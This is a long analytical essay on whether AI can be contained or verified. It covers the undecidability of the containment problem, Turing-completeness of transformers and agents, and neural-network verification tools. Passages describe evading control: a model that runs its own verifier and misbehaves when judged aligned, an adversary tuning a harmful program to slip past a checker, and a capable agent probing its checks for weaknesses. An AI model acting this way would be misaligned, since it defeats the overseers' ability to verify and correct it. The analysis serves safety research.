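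CSER makes the same objection in terms of engineering. Engineers choose which programs to write, so they don't face arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict, and researchers have formally verified software as complicated as an operating system. CSER points out that mathematics is similar, since no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER was responding to press coverage as well as to the paper, because many popular summaries had presented the result as proof that complex AI can't avoid unintended consequences.

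The objection is correct, but choosing a particular program is not enough. HaltHarm is a particular program, only two lines long. The proof of Theorem 1 uses HaltHarm in every case and varies only the input, so no algorithm can sort all of HaltHarm's inputs into harmful and harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues use Assumption 2 to answer the objection in advance, as CSER acknowledges. If a superintelligence will run any program in its input, then no algorithm can sort all of its inputs either, however carefully the engineers chose it.

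This answer works only if the assumption is stronger than it sounds. The ability to run any program does not make a machine's harmfulness undecidable unless its harmful actions also depend on how arbitrary computations turn out. For example, a program that runs any T on any I in isolation and then prints "done" can simulate a universal machine, just as HaltHarm can, and somebody could write it in a language that includes HarmHumans(). No algorithm can predict in every case whether it will print "done", but it never harms anyone because it never uses the harmful instruction.

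The simplest machine of that kind runs any program it receives, including one that consists of the single instruction HarmHumans(). It is therefore easy to show that the machine is not safe on every input, but which inputs would cause it to harm humans is undecidable.

CSER responds to Assumption 2 by arguing that engineers could build an AI that surpasses people at every task they routinely face but doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a superintelligence would presumably run programs that are likely to finish and to help. CSER also uses Turing's remark against the assumption. A person with paper and pencil could carry out any program, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle.

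This seems right as a point about what is possible, though an agent that writes and runs its own code comes much closer to satisfying Assumption 2 than a neural network alone does. CSER also describes the unintended consequences of complex programs as a great potential source of risk, and doesn't claim that AI will be predictable in practice.

Gumbau Mezquita defends a version of the impossibility claim that allows for CSER's point: no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive general AI systems infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time, but people may still be able to verify one fixed system at one moment. If the system then rewrites itself, no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will still hold after the next change.

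Here too, a problem that can't be solved in general may be solvable in a particular case. Engineers could let the system adopt only changes that come with a computer-checkable proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita mentions this method and considers it a sacrifice, because the system must forgo every improvement that nobody can prove safe. The size of that sacrifice depends on how many useful changes have such proofs, which the theorem doesn't settle.

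### What the paper means by "contain"

Control(R, D) must be both sound and complete, meaning that it must stop every harmful program and let every harmless one run. Alfonseca and colleagues require both in their definition, under which a superintelligent machine is containable only if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise".

A gatekeeper that blocks every program is sound, like the spam filter that blocks all mail. It fails the paper's definition of containment only because it also blocks harmless programs. This gives "contain" an odd meaning. Suppose a government seals a superintelligence in a vault for a thousand years and nothing gets out. By the paper's definition, the government has not contained the machine if anything it would have done was harmless.

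Many gatekeepers fall between the perfect one and the one that blocks everything. One might simulate a program for a million steps and release it only if it finishes in that time without doing harm. As long as the simulation is accurate, this gatekeeper never releases a harmful program. For example, it might check HaltHarm with the T that counts in twos. If T starts from 4, the simulation reaches HarmHumans() and the gatekeeper rightly blocks the program. If T starts from 5, the simulation is still running after a million steps, so the gatekeeper blocks a program that would have harmed nobody.

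A programmer could then add a rule about odd and even numbers, and the gatekeeper would release the second program too. Each correct rule of this kind reduces false alarms without releasing any harmful programs. Theorem 1 implies only that the gatekeeper will always block some harmless programs, however many rules the programmer adds.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, turn this into advice for designers. They accept that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But engineers can start from a few components that provably have a desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. This method can produce infinitely many systems, all with that property. A checker that accepts only these systems will never approve one that lacks the property, but it will also reject every safe system built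 differently.

Melo and colleagues also describe an AI version of Flip. An adversarial model contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the model's own code and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned". A sound verifier rejects this model. The model would then have behaved well, so the only error is one false alarm.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede part of this in the 2021 version. They compare containment to checking source code, another undecidable problem, where researchers have made progress by accepting approximate solutions. They write that, in the best case, people deciding whether a machine is harmful will have to tolerate "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate."

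The concession is limited, because a sound check errs only by rejecting safe programs. But if a check sometimes passes harmful programs, a small error rate can be misleading. Suppose a checker passes one in every million harmful programs. If people submit a million harmful programs written without the checker in mind, about one gets through. An adversary who has studied the checker needs to find only one such program and can then submit it every time.

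The paper's discussion makes a weaker claim than its title. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee. Nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain reaction ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day and are confident "for all practical purposes" that it won't. They say it is "not obvious" whether such confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, and that computability theory cannot answer the question. But they dismiss formal verification as too restricted for machines that take in the state of the world.

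### The busy beaver

Alfonseca and colleagues convey how hard containment would be in practice by comparing it with a game that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The game uses Turing machines, which are very simple computers that move along an endless tape and read one symbol at a time. Depending on the symbol and the machine's internal state, the machine writes a symbol, moves left or right and switches to another state. Every machine with a given number of states and two symbols starts on a blank tape, and those that never stop are disqualified. The busy beaver is the remaining machine that leaves the most marks on its tape, and identifying it requires knowing which machines stop.

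When the paper came out, mathematicians knew the winners only for machines with up to four states. The best five-state machine known then, found in 1989, left 4,098 marks and stopped after 47,176,870 steps. About forty other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that judging whether a superintelligence can harm people is harder than settling the five-state case, since its program would be far larger than theirs.

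In 2024 an online collaboration called bbchallenge, most of whose members had no academic post, solved the five-state case by proving that the 1989 machine is the winner. They wrote the proof in Coq, a program that checks every step. Blanchard and colleagues explain that the proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops.

No universal method for this can exist, so the collaboration wrote a series of deciders, each of which handles a large family of machines. Nearly all of them generalise the remark about odd numbers. They look for a set of situations that includes the machine's current one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops. All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, about one in fourteen million, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. No computer could simulate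 that many steps one by one, but an ordinary laptop could check the entire proof in about thirteen hours.

People have been too pessimistic about such problems before. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless". Allen Brady published a solution in 1983, but in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state result.

So a general question can be undecidable even though nearly two hundred million instances of it have been settled, including some very hard ones. Alfonseca and colleagues had already noted in the 2021 version that undecidability doesn't prevent anyone from solving the busy beaver problem for a given number of states, but that the algorithms needed become more complex without limit as the number grows.

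The growth shows up quickly. The six-state problem remains unsolved, and bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, which tracks progress on it, lists 608 essentially different machines as undecided on 30 October 2026. One of them, Antihydra, amounts to a short puzzle about a sequence of numbers that starts at 8. Each even number n is followed by 3n/2 and each odd number n by (3n − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60. Antihydra stops only if, at some point, the odd numbers so far outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

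A probabilistic estimate puts the chance that Antihydra ever halts at less than one in 10^224,000,000, so mathematicians are almost certain that it runs forever, but they have no proof. Antihydra turned up in a list of all the six-state machines; nobody designed it to be difficult. CSER may be right that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle, but programs that are merely very hard to predict can arise by accident.

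Progress in mathematics can move a case from unknown to known. One machine with 744 states stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim connected with the distribution of prime numbers, is false. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis in Lean, another proof-checking language, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The 744-state machine therefore never stops, so a version of HaltHarm that ran it first would be harmless, which nobody could have proved in 2021.

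Some individual programs are harmless but cannot be proved harmless from a given set of axioms. For example, a machine with 748 states searches for a contradiction in the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 implies that nobody can prove from those axioms that it never stops. If HaltHarm ran this machine in its first line, the program would almost certainly be harmless, but a checker that relied on those axioms could never certify it. To get the checker's approval, an engineer would have to remove either the search or the harmful instruction that follows it.

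## Does the proof apply to neural networks and AI agents?

The containment proof doesn't mention neural networks, but the paper that presents it connects it to current machine learning. Journalists and researchers have since made the same connection for similar results.

### How the theorem became a claim about machine learning

Alfonseca and colleagues introduce the problem of controlling superintelligence with an example from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to increase a score. By 2015, such a system had reached human level at classic arcade games. They write that this points to machines that "aim at maximizing their own survival", using internal representations that people may find hard to understand. They later add that machine learning makes a superintelligence's behavior harder to predict.

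These remarks are background, and the proof does not depend on them or on any facts about neural networks. The remark about survival is also exaggerated. The arcade system learned to raise its score, and staying alive in the game mattered only because it helped the system do that.

The paper reached a wide audience in January 2021 through a press release from the Max Planck Society, where Cebrian and Rahwan worked. The headline, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, is about control, although the theorem is about predicting harm. In the release, Cebrian said that machines already perform some important tasks "without programmers fully understanding how they learned it", and asked whether this could become uncontrollable and dangerous.

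That is a reasonable question, but the theorem doesn't help answer it, because understanding a program is different from predicting what it will do. HaltHarm is two lines long and easy to understand, yet no algorithm can predict what it will do on every input. A large network is certain to finish and give an answer, even though nobody knows in detail how it recognises a cat.

Rahwan said in the same release that if a containment algorithm gave no answer, nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped the harmful AI, which would make the algorithm "unusable". But the AI's owners can keep the AI locked up and treat the lack of an answer by a deadline as a refusal, as with the gatekeeper that has a limit of a million steps.

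The Next Web's *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) repeated both statements. It described superintelligence as still "confined to the realms of fantasy", but used Cebrian's remark to suggest that it was getting closer. Neither text claims that the theorem covers existing machines, but a reader could easily get that impression because both mention the theorem and the machines together without an argument connecting them.

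In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use the theorems of Turing and Gödel to argue that any "sufficiently expressive" AI system will behave in undecidable ways. The argument covers a given system only if that system is expressive enough. For the containment proof, this means the system must meet Assumption 2, which requires that it can run any program and has a harmful action available.

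### A single run of a network

A network carries out the same fixed series of calculations whatever its input. It has no loop that could go on forever, so it always finishes. It also can't run every program, because some programs need more steps than the network has. Assumption 2 is therefore false for a single run of a network.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that a network whose input is L bits long has 2^L possible inputs. A checker can run the network on each one and pass the result to a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for that input. This settles whether the network is safe by the judge's standard, so they call the problem "decidable, though intractable".

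"Intractable" is an understatement for a language model. Suppose that a model has 100,000 possible tokens and a context window, the longest text it can take in at once, of one million tokens. Each of the million places can hold any of the 100,000 tokens, so the number of full-length inputs is

100,000^1,000,000 = (10^5)^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000

which is a one followed by five million zeros. A computer that had checked a billion billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36 of them. Short inputs are hardly better, since there are already 10^100 texts of twenty tokens. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 steps, or about 10^24, as a tractable limit. That is enough to check every input of four tokens, but not every input of five.

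Checking inputs one at a time is therefore infeasible, although it is possible in principle. A useful guarantee has to cover enormous numbers of inputs with a single argument, as the remark about odd numbers did for HaltHarm.

Melo and colleagues also propose a less demanding method, checking each output as it appears. If the judge rejects an output, the software replaces it with a standard reply that the judge accepts. In their example, a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might produce 1.3, which is not a probability. A final step that forces every value into the range from 0 to 1 prevents this for all pictures.

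This method gives a guarantee, but only as good as the judge, and the judge must always reach a verdict. That is a problem if the outputs are programs. Suppose a language model writes, in a few hundred tokens, a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and does damage if it finds one. A judge can easily reject the text for containing a damaging instruction, but determining whether the program would ever do damage is an instance of the harming problem. A limit on length makes the number of possible programs finite, so a correct table of verdicts exists, but the unsolved six-state busy beaver machines show that people have been unable to complete such a table even for very small programs.

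### A model that writes text

Software produces a reply by running the model once per token until the model outputs an end token. The model isn't guaranteed to output one, so in practice the software also stops after a fixed number of tokens. The whole reply therefore takes at most a known number of runs, and the argument for a single run applies to it too.

Even without the limit, a model that sees only a fixed window of text is not a universal machine. Schuurmans (2023) notes in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that if such a model always responds to the same text in the same way, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Imagine a model that has two tokens, A and B, and sees only the last three. There are eight possible windows, from AAA to BBB, so one must recur after at most eight steps, and from then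 on the text repeats itself. A checker can therefore tell whether the model will ever stop by running it until it either stops or repeats a window, though with a realistic window size this could take impractically long.

Many papers nevertheless claim that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are Turing-complete, meaning they can compute anything a universal machine can. *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) examines the assumptions behind these claims. Most of the proofs concern a family of ever larger networks instead of one fixed network. These proofs all let the context window grow, and all but two also let the numbers inside the network become more precise or assume unlimited precision from the start.

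Unlimited precision is a powerful assumption, because a single number with endless digits could store the text of a whole library. Real models often store each number in 16 bits, which allows only 65,536 values. A proof about a family of ever-larger models is like a proof that for every sum there is a pocket calculator with a wide enough display. It doesn't show that a single calculator can do every sum.

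Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing-complete, even if it can read texts of any length and write out intermediate steps. For example, no such transformer can correctly answer all of the sums 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on, which all have different answers. In a long enough text, the numbers that encode a token's position begin to repeat, and the influence of a single token can round down to zero.

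For a transformer with unlimited precision, Qiao and colleagues calculate how much one token can matter. In a text of n tokens, changing any token except the last changes the output by at most

C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where L is the number of layers and C is a constant for that network. With three layers, the bound is 250 times smaller for a text of a million tokens than for a text of a thousand. But changing one digit in a long sum can change the answer. A transformer that must prefer each correct token to its nearest rival by a fixed margin will therefore fail on some long sums. Whether an unlimited-precision transformer could be Turing-complete without such conditions is an open question.

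### An agent with memory and tools

These limits disappear once the model can use an outside memory. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a language model from Google, to a store of named values and made the combination imitate a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols. Each state has its own prompt. In every cycle, the software puts the symbol at the machine's current position into the prompt. The model replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, and the software saves the result. Schuurmans did not retrain the model, and kept the connecting software too simple to be universal by itself.

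Schuurmans had to check the model's replies to only a small set of prompts, at most one for each combination of state and symbol, to show that the imitation was exact. The proof that this system can run any program therefore depends on knowing exactly what the model does with about thirty inputs, so people can predict some components perfectly even in a universal system.

Schuurmans and colleagues later dispensed with the outside memory in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) by using the text itself as the memory. The method depends on a detail of the software, which drops a token from the front of the text at each step and adds new ones at the end. If it adds only one token, the text can never grow, but if it can add two, the text can become as long as the computation needs. Cui and colleagues compare several such arrangements, all with a fixed model:

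| How the software handles long text | Working memory | What the system can compute |
|---|---|---|
| It replaces older text with a short summary | Fixed | Only simple tasks; it can't compare two texts of arbitrary length |
| It drops one token and adds one | As long as the input | Anything that fits in that much memory |
| It drops one token and adds up to two | Unlimited | Anything a universal machine can |
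| It lets the model read and write a separate memory | Unlimited | Anything a universal machine can |

They conclude that this software affects computing power more than the model does. Several coding agents summarise their older text, which on its own would put them in the weakest class. But they can usually run programs too, and Cui and colleagues point out that a system that can run Python is universal whatever model it contains. The payroll agent is therefore as universal as the computer it works on.

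A system can be universal without being intelligent. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that even language models with random weights can perform any computation by generating text. Such a model is untrained and writes gibberish. The containment proof requires only universality and a harmful instruction, so it applies equally to a superintelligence and to an untrained model with a dangerous tool.

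Qiao and colleagues prove that agents of a more familiar design are also Turing-complete. In these agents, one call to a model selects the next action, another carries it out, and software writes the result to memory. Each cycle imitates one step of a Turing machine, so the memory must be able to grow with the length of the computation. They also tested this loop on 1,300 arithmetic problems with up to thirty operations each. The language model GLM4.5-air solved 73% of the problems in a single reply and 83% as an agent, and the gap was 35 percentage points on the longest problems. The agent still got 216 problems wrong. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

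The containment theorem applies to an idealised agent that has unlimited memory, will run any program in its input and takes a harmful action depending on the result. No algorithm can predict in every case whether such an agent will do harm.

A real agent runs on a computer with limited memory. A one-terabyte disk holds 8 × 10^12 bits, so it has 2^(8 × 10^12) possible states. If the computer is sealed, every program on it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so the harming problem is decidable in principle for that computer. Checking all those states would be even less feasible than checking every prompt. Melo and colleagues add that the check would require a much larger computer, whose own behaviour would then need checking. An agent with internet access could also store data on other machines, so its developers may not know how much memory it has.

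### Are systems that always stop easier to verify?

Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems that are certain to stop. Each call to a model finishes, but an agent that keeps calling the model until the task is done may run forever, so a judge waiting for the final result might never receive it. A counter outside the model solves this by limiting the number of calls. The payroll agent might get a thousand, after which the software ends the job regardless of the model's output. The limit has to include the tools, because a single call could start a program that never ends or that keeps running after the agent has stopped.

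They also suggest putting the limit into the agent's goal:

U = R − C(t)

Here R is the reward for a result and C(t) is a penalty that keeps rising with time. If no result is worth more than 100 points and the penalty grows by one point per minute, then U is negative for even the best result after 100 minutes. The penalty stops only an agent that aims at U, so relying on it means assuming much of the alignment that developers wanted to verify. An outside counter works on any agent that can't tamper with it.

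According to Melo and colleagues, if a system is certain to stop, its other properties, including alignment, are also decidable. This is true if the system's inputs are also limited, as in their neural network example, but certainty that it will stop is not enough by itself.

Consider a program that receives a number n, runs another program T for up to n steps, and does damage if T finishes in that time. This program stops on every input. If T starts at 4 and adds 2 until it reaches exactly 10, with each addition taking one step, the program does damage whenever n is 3 or more. If T starts at 5, it never reaches 10, so the program never does damage. To determine for any T whether some n leads to damage, a checker would have to determine whether T ever finishes, which is the halting problem.

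So developers need to limit inputs as well as running time. A language model's context window limits the input to a single run. An agent that reads files and web pages as it works has an input limit only if the software restricts how much it can read in total.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that a restriction to finite, halting machines only moves the difficulty elsewhere. The reply uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem, published in 1950, that no algorithm can determine, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true of all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects and the relations between them, such as the computers in an office and the cables that connect them.

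The proof again relies on the halting problem. A computation can be laid out as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each place in memory. For any machine, there is a logical statement that describes a correct computation ending in a stop. Some finite grid fits the description if the machine stops, and none does if it runs forever. An algorithm that could tell whether such a statement is false for all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations.

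Trakhtenbrot's theorem is correct, but it concerns systems of every finite size at once. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for any one fixed finite system. It is also decidable for all systems up to a given size, because there are only finitely many of them. If the payroll agent can never use more than one terabyte, it has only finitely many possible future versions, however it rewrites itself. The theorem is an obstacle only if nobody can set such a limit.

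Gumbau Mezquita's point about difficulty is stronger. Chess has a finite number of positions, around 10^44, but no computer could examine them all. Similarly, for some safety properties of a fixed system, no known method of checking is fast in every case. Some cases may still be quick to check, and other properties may be easy.

A separate theorem in the same paper concerns systems that modify themselves, using a rule that turns each program into its next version. For many such rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will have the same status, safe or unsafe, as the current one. Gumbau Mezquita infers that even when people know that the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be.

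Even when the theorem holds, it can be possible to predict whether a program known to be safe will have a safe next version. In an example from the paper, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input. The rule that produces the next version keeps the program's answer for the input 0 and removes all its other answers, so the next version of every safe program is unsafe. If people already know that the current version is safe, an algorithm that always predicts "the next version will be unsafe" is always right. The theorem still holds for this rule, but only because no algorithm can tell which programs are safe to begin with.

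A weaker claim is true: no algorithm can predict, for every possible update, whether it will make a harmless system do harm. Suppose an update turns the system into HaltHarm with some program T built in. The new version does harm only if T finishes, and no algorithm can predict that for every T. A sound check can still reject every update that adds a harmful instruction.

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if a system can make only a small, fixed set of changes, though this limits its ability to improve itself. The payroll agent's weights are already fixed during a task. Its developers could also lock the surrounding software and let the agent edit only its notes. The notes would still affect what it did next, so any check would have to cover every set of notes it could write. If the developers allow larger changes, they can pause the system after each one so that the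 new version doesn't act before it has been checked.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Universal machines that can do harm are common. A laptop connected to a hospital's drug pump is one, apart from its limited memory. So is Turing's person computing with paper and pencil, if that person also has a hammer. Suppose a clerk is told to work through a program by hand and to smash a window if the program ever finishes. No algorithm can predict, for every program, whether an obedient clerk will smash the window. This doesn't make laptops or people impossible to contain in the everyday sense. Hospitals use computers safely most of the time, and prisons hold people.

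This objection, which develops CSER's point about Turing's remark, refutes the inference from "this system can run any program" to "people cannot confine this system", but not the theorem itself. Alfonseca and colleagues partly accept the objection in their remark about phones, but suggest that a superintelligence may not deserve the same trust.

They may well be right, but the reason must then be something that phones lack. An ordinary program doesn't look for mistakes in the software that checks it, and most prisoners are not far cleverer than their guards. A very capable agent might look for weaknesses and find them. Bostrom gave reasons to expect this. The halting problem gives no reason to expect it, because it applies equally to phones and superintelligences.

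The comparison with laptops and people is not reassuring about agents either. Prisoners escape through unlocked doors and computers catch viruses through faulty software, and neither failure is caused by undecidability.

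## Can a particular network be proved safe?

Undecidability does not rule out proofs about a single run of a neural network, but there are too many possible inputs to check one by one. Network verification instead proves claims about a whole region of inputs at once. It works well on small networks and narrow claims, but large language models are far too big for present methods. Separately, nobody can write the claim that matters most about these models as a formula.

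### Bounding every output at once

A verifier is given a network, a region of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the verifier's task as showing that no input in the region leads to an unsafe output. For a program that labels photographs, the region might contain every picture that differs from a particular cat photograph by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel. The unsafe outputs would be all labels other than "cat".

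A network small enough to check by hand has one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. This is true, since y is largest at x = 0 and x = 1, where it equals 1. The simplest verifiers track only the lowest and highest value each quantity could have. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 stays between −1 and 1, so h₁ stays between 0 and 1, and the same goes for h₂. Adding the upper limits gives y ≤ 2, which is correct but too weak to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The method does not account for the fact that both units receive the same x, so at least one of them is always 0.

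Splitting the region at x = 0.5 fixes this. In the lower half, 2x − 1 is never positive, so h₁ is 0 and y is at most 1. In the upper half, h₂ is 0, and y is again at most 1. So y is at most 1 across the whole region, which is a stronger result than the engineer asked for.

Sharper bounds can make the split unnecessary. When z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Substituting z = 2x − 1 gives h₁ ≤ x, and z = 1 − 2x gives h₂ ≤ 1 − x. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools pass linear bounds through the layers and split the problem where the bounds are too loose.

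### Why the worst case is hard

Splitting can take a lot of computation. Each unit of this kind is either off, passing on 0, or on, passing on its sum. Once a verifier has fixed which units are on, the network reduces to a single linear formula, which is easy to bound. But n units have 2^n on–off patterns, so thirty units have more than a billion.

Some networks do have that many pieces. The graph of y falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1, so it has two straight pieces. If y goes into a second copy of the same two units, the new output has four pieces, and a third copy makes eight. Twenty copies have only forty units but produce more than a million pieces. Each added copy doubles the work for a verifier that checks the pieces one at a time. A verifier can avoid that work here because each copy turns a number between 0 and 1 into another number between 0 and 1, so the final output stays in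 that range however many copies there are.

Verifiers often find shortcuts of this kind. Within a small region of inputs, many units stay on or stay off, so the verifier doesn't have to check both cases for them. One standard test uses 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, so it has about 2 × 10^90 on/off patterns. When researchers first verified these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, three tools settled all 186 questions in the test, with a limit of about two minutes per question.

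No known shortcut for proving a network safe works on every network, because a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle lists conditions on true-or-false variables, each of the form "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", and asks whether some assignment satisfies them all. If true is 1 and false is 0, a single unit, max(0, c − a − b), gives 0 when this condition holds and 1 when it fails. Two more units per variable can detect inputs between 0 and 1, because max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Proving that no input makes all these values 0 at once is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

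3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a solution is quick to check and that a fast method of finding one would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, and this open question is called P versus NP. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* credits Guy Katz and colleagues with proving in 2017 that verifying networks of this type is at least as hard as 3-SAT, and says this is why verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete. Strictly, the search for an unsafe input is NP-complete, and proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which is called coNP-complete.

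These results are about the hardest cases. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all, even though 100 variables allow about 10^30 assignments. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, says more generally that NP-completeness used to be a reason to give up and is now a starting point for trying other approaches.

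Transformers are no easier to verify in the worst case, because a transformer with units like those above is an ordinary network of the kind that Katz and colleagues studied if its attention layers, which pick out which earlier tokens matter, contribute nothing. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) adds that a verifier that can only run the model, without inspecting its internals, must in the worst case try every text in the region, since any text it skips might be unsafe. The paper concludes that practical verification needs regions that a compact rule can describe, such as all texts that follow a certain grammar.

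*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues against the alternative of limiting how much the output can change when the input changes a little, because such limits multiply from layer to layer. If each of fifty layers may double a change, the limit for the whole network is a factor of about 10^15, even if the network never amplifies anything that much. Making the limit strict enough to be useful also spreads attention across tokens, so the model can no longer pick out one sharply.

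### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

For a quarter of a century, many computer scientists relied on a stronger assumption than the absence of a fast method. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, AI models refuted it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

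2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

up to constants. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c works. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored, it is 1 for 65,536 variables and still one half for 2^256 variables, which is approaching the number of atoms in the observable universe. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, whose core an internal Claude model found without human input. Both results have proofs in Lean.

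The refutation removes the support for many claims that particular problems must be slow to solve, possibly including network verification. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that, for several basic questions about networks, simple enumeration is essentially the best possible method as the number of inputs grows. Such precise lower bounds on running time generally depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

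But losing a proof that a problem is slow to solve does not provide a fast way to solve it. Verification is still NP-complete, and P versus NP is still open. The new algorithm will not make any verifier faster either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even its best version tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, so no computer could store such a puzzle.

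### What verifiers can do now

The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for proving a true claim or finding an input that breaks a false one, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. Nearly a third of the questions came from one set about very small networks, and without that set its rate was 91%. Its results on seven of the 24 sets show how much depends on the task:

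| Task | Parameters | Claims proved | Claims refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying messages to a chatbot | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advising aircraft on turns | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Labelling images with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Planning flows in a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Reading traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
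| Sorting images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Labelling images with VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16, an older image classifier, is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it, though some allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but more than a third of the claims about them were still unresolved after 100 seconds each. These transformers had only two or three layers because the researchers who proposed the test had shrunk them to make them easier to verify, and they labelled only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

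A language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times larger than VGG-16 and 13 million times larger than the biggest of these transformers. A safety proof for such a model would also have to cover far more. Each image proof covers only tiny changes to one picture, so a second photograph of the same cat needs a new proof. An agent may run a model hundreds of times to complete one task, on texts that nobody has seen in advance.

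The percentages depend on how the questions and networks were chosen, so they don't estimate the result for a random network. For several sets, the proposers removed questions that a simple method could already answer, which makes the tools look weaker than they are. But they also chose networks that the tools had some chance of handling. Some researchers train networks to make proofs about them easier. Ladner and colleagues list such networks for a standard set of small images. One trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 labelled 84% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the label stable for 66%. On harder sets like this one, guarantees against larger changes come with much lower accuracy. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for the same design fell to 57% and 35%.

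Like other programs, verifiers have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers rejected as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94. On the small transformers, a tool named ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims, 77 more than the winner. That may be a real advance, but a tool that declared everything safe would have received the same score, because the proposers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples.

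Rounding can also make a proof differ from the machine it describes. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round after each step, and two computers may round differently. Ladner and colleagues note that an input very close to the limit can count as safe on one set-up and unsafe on another.

### Harm has no formula

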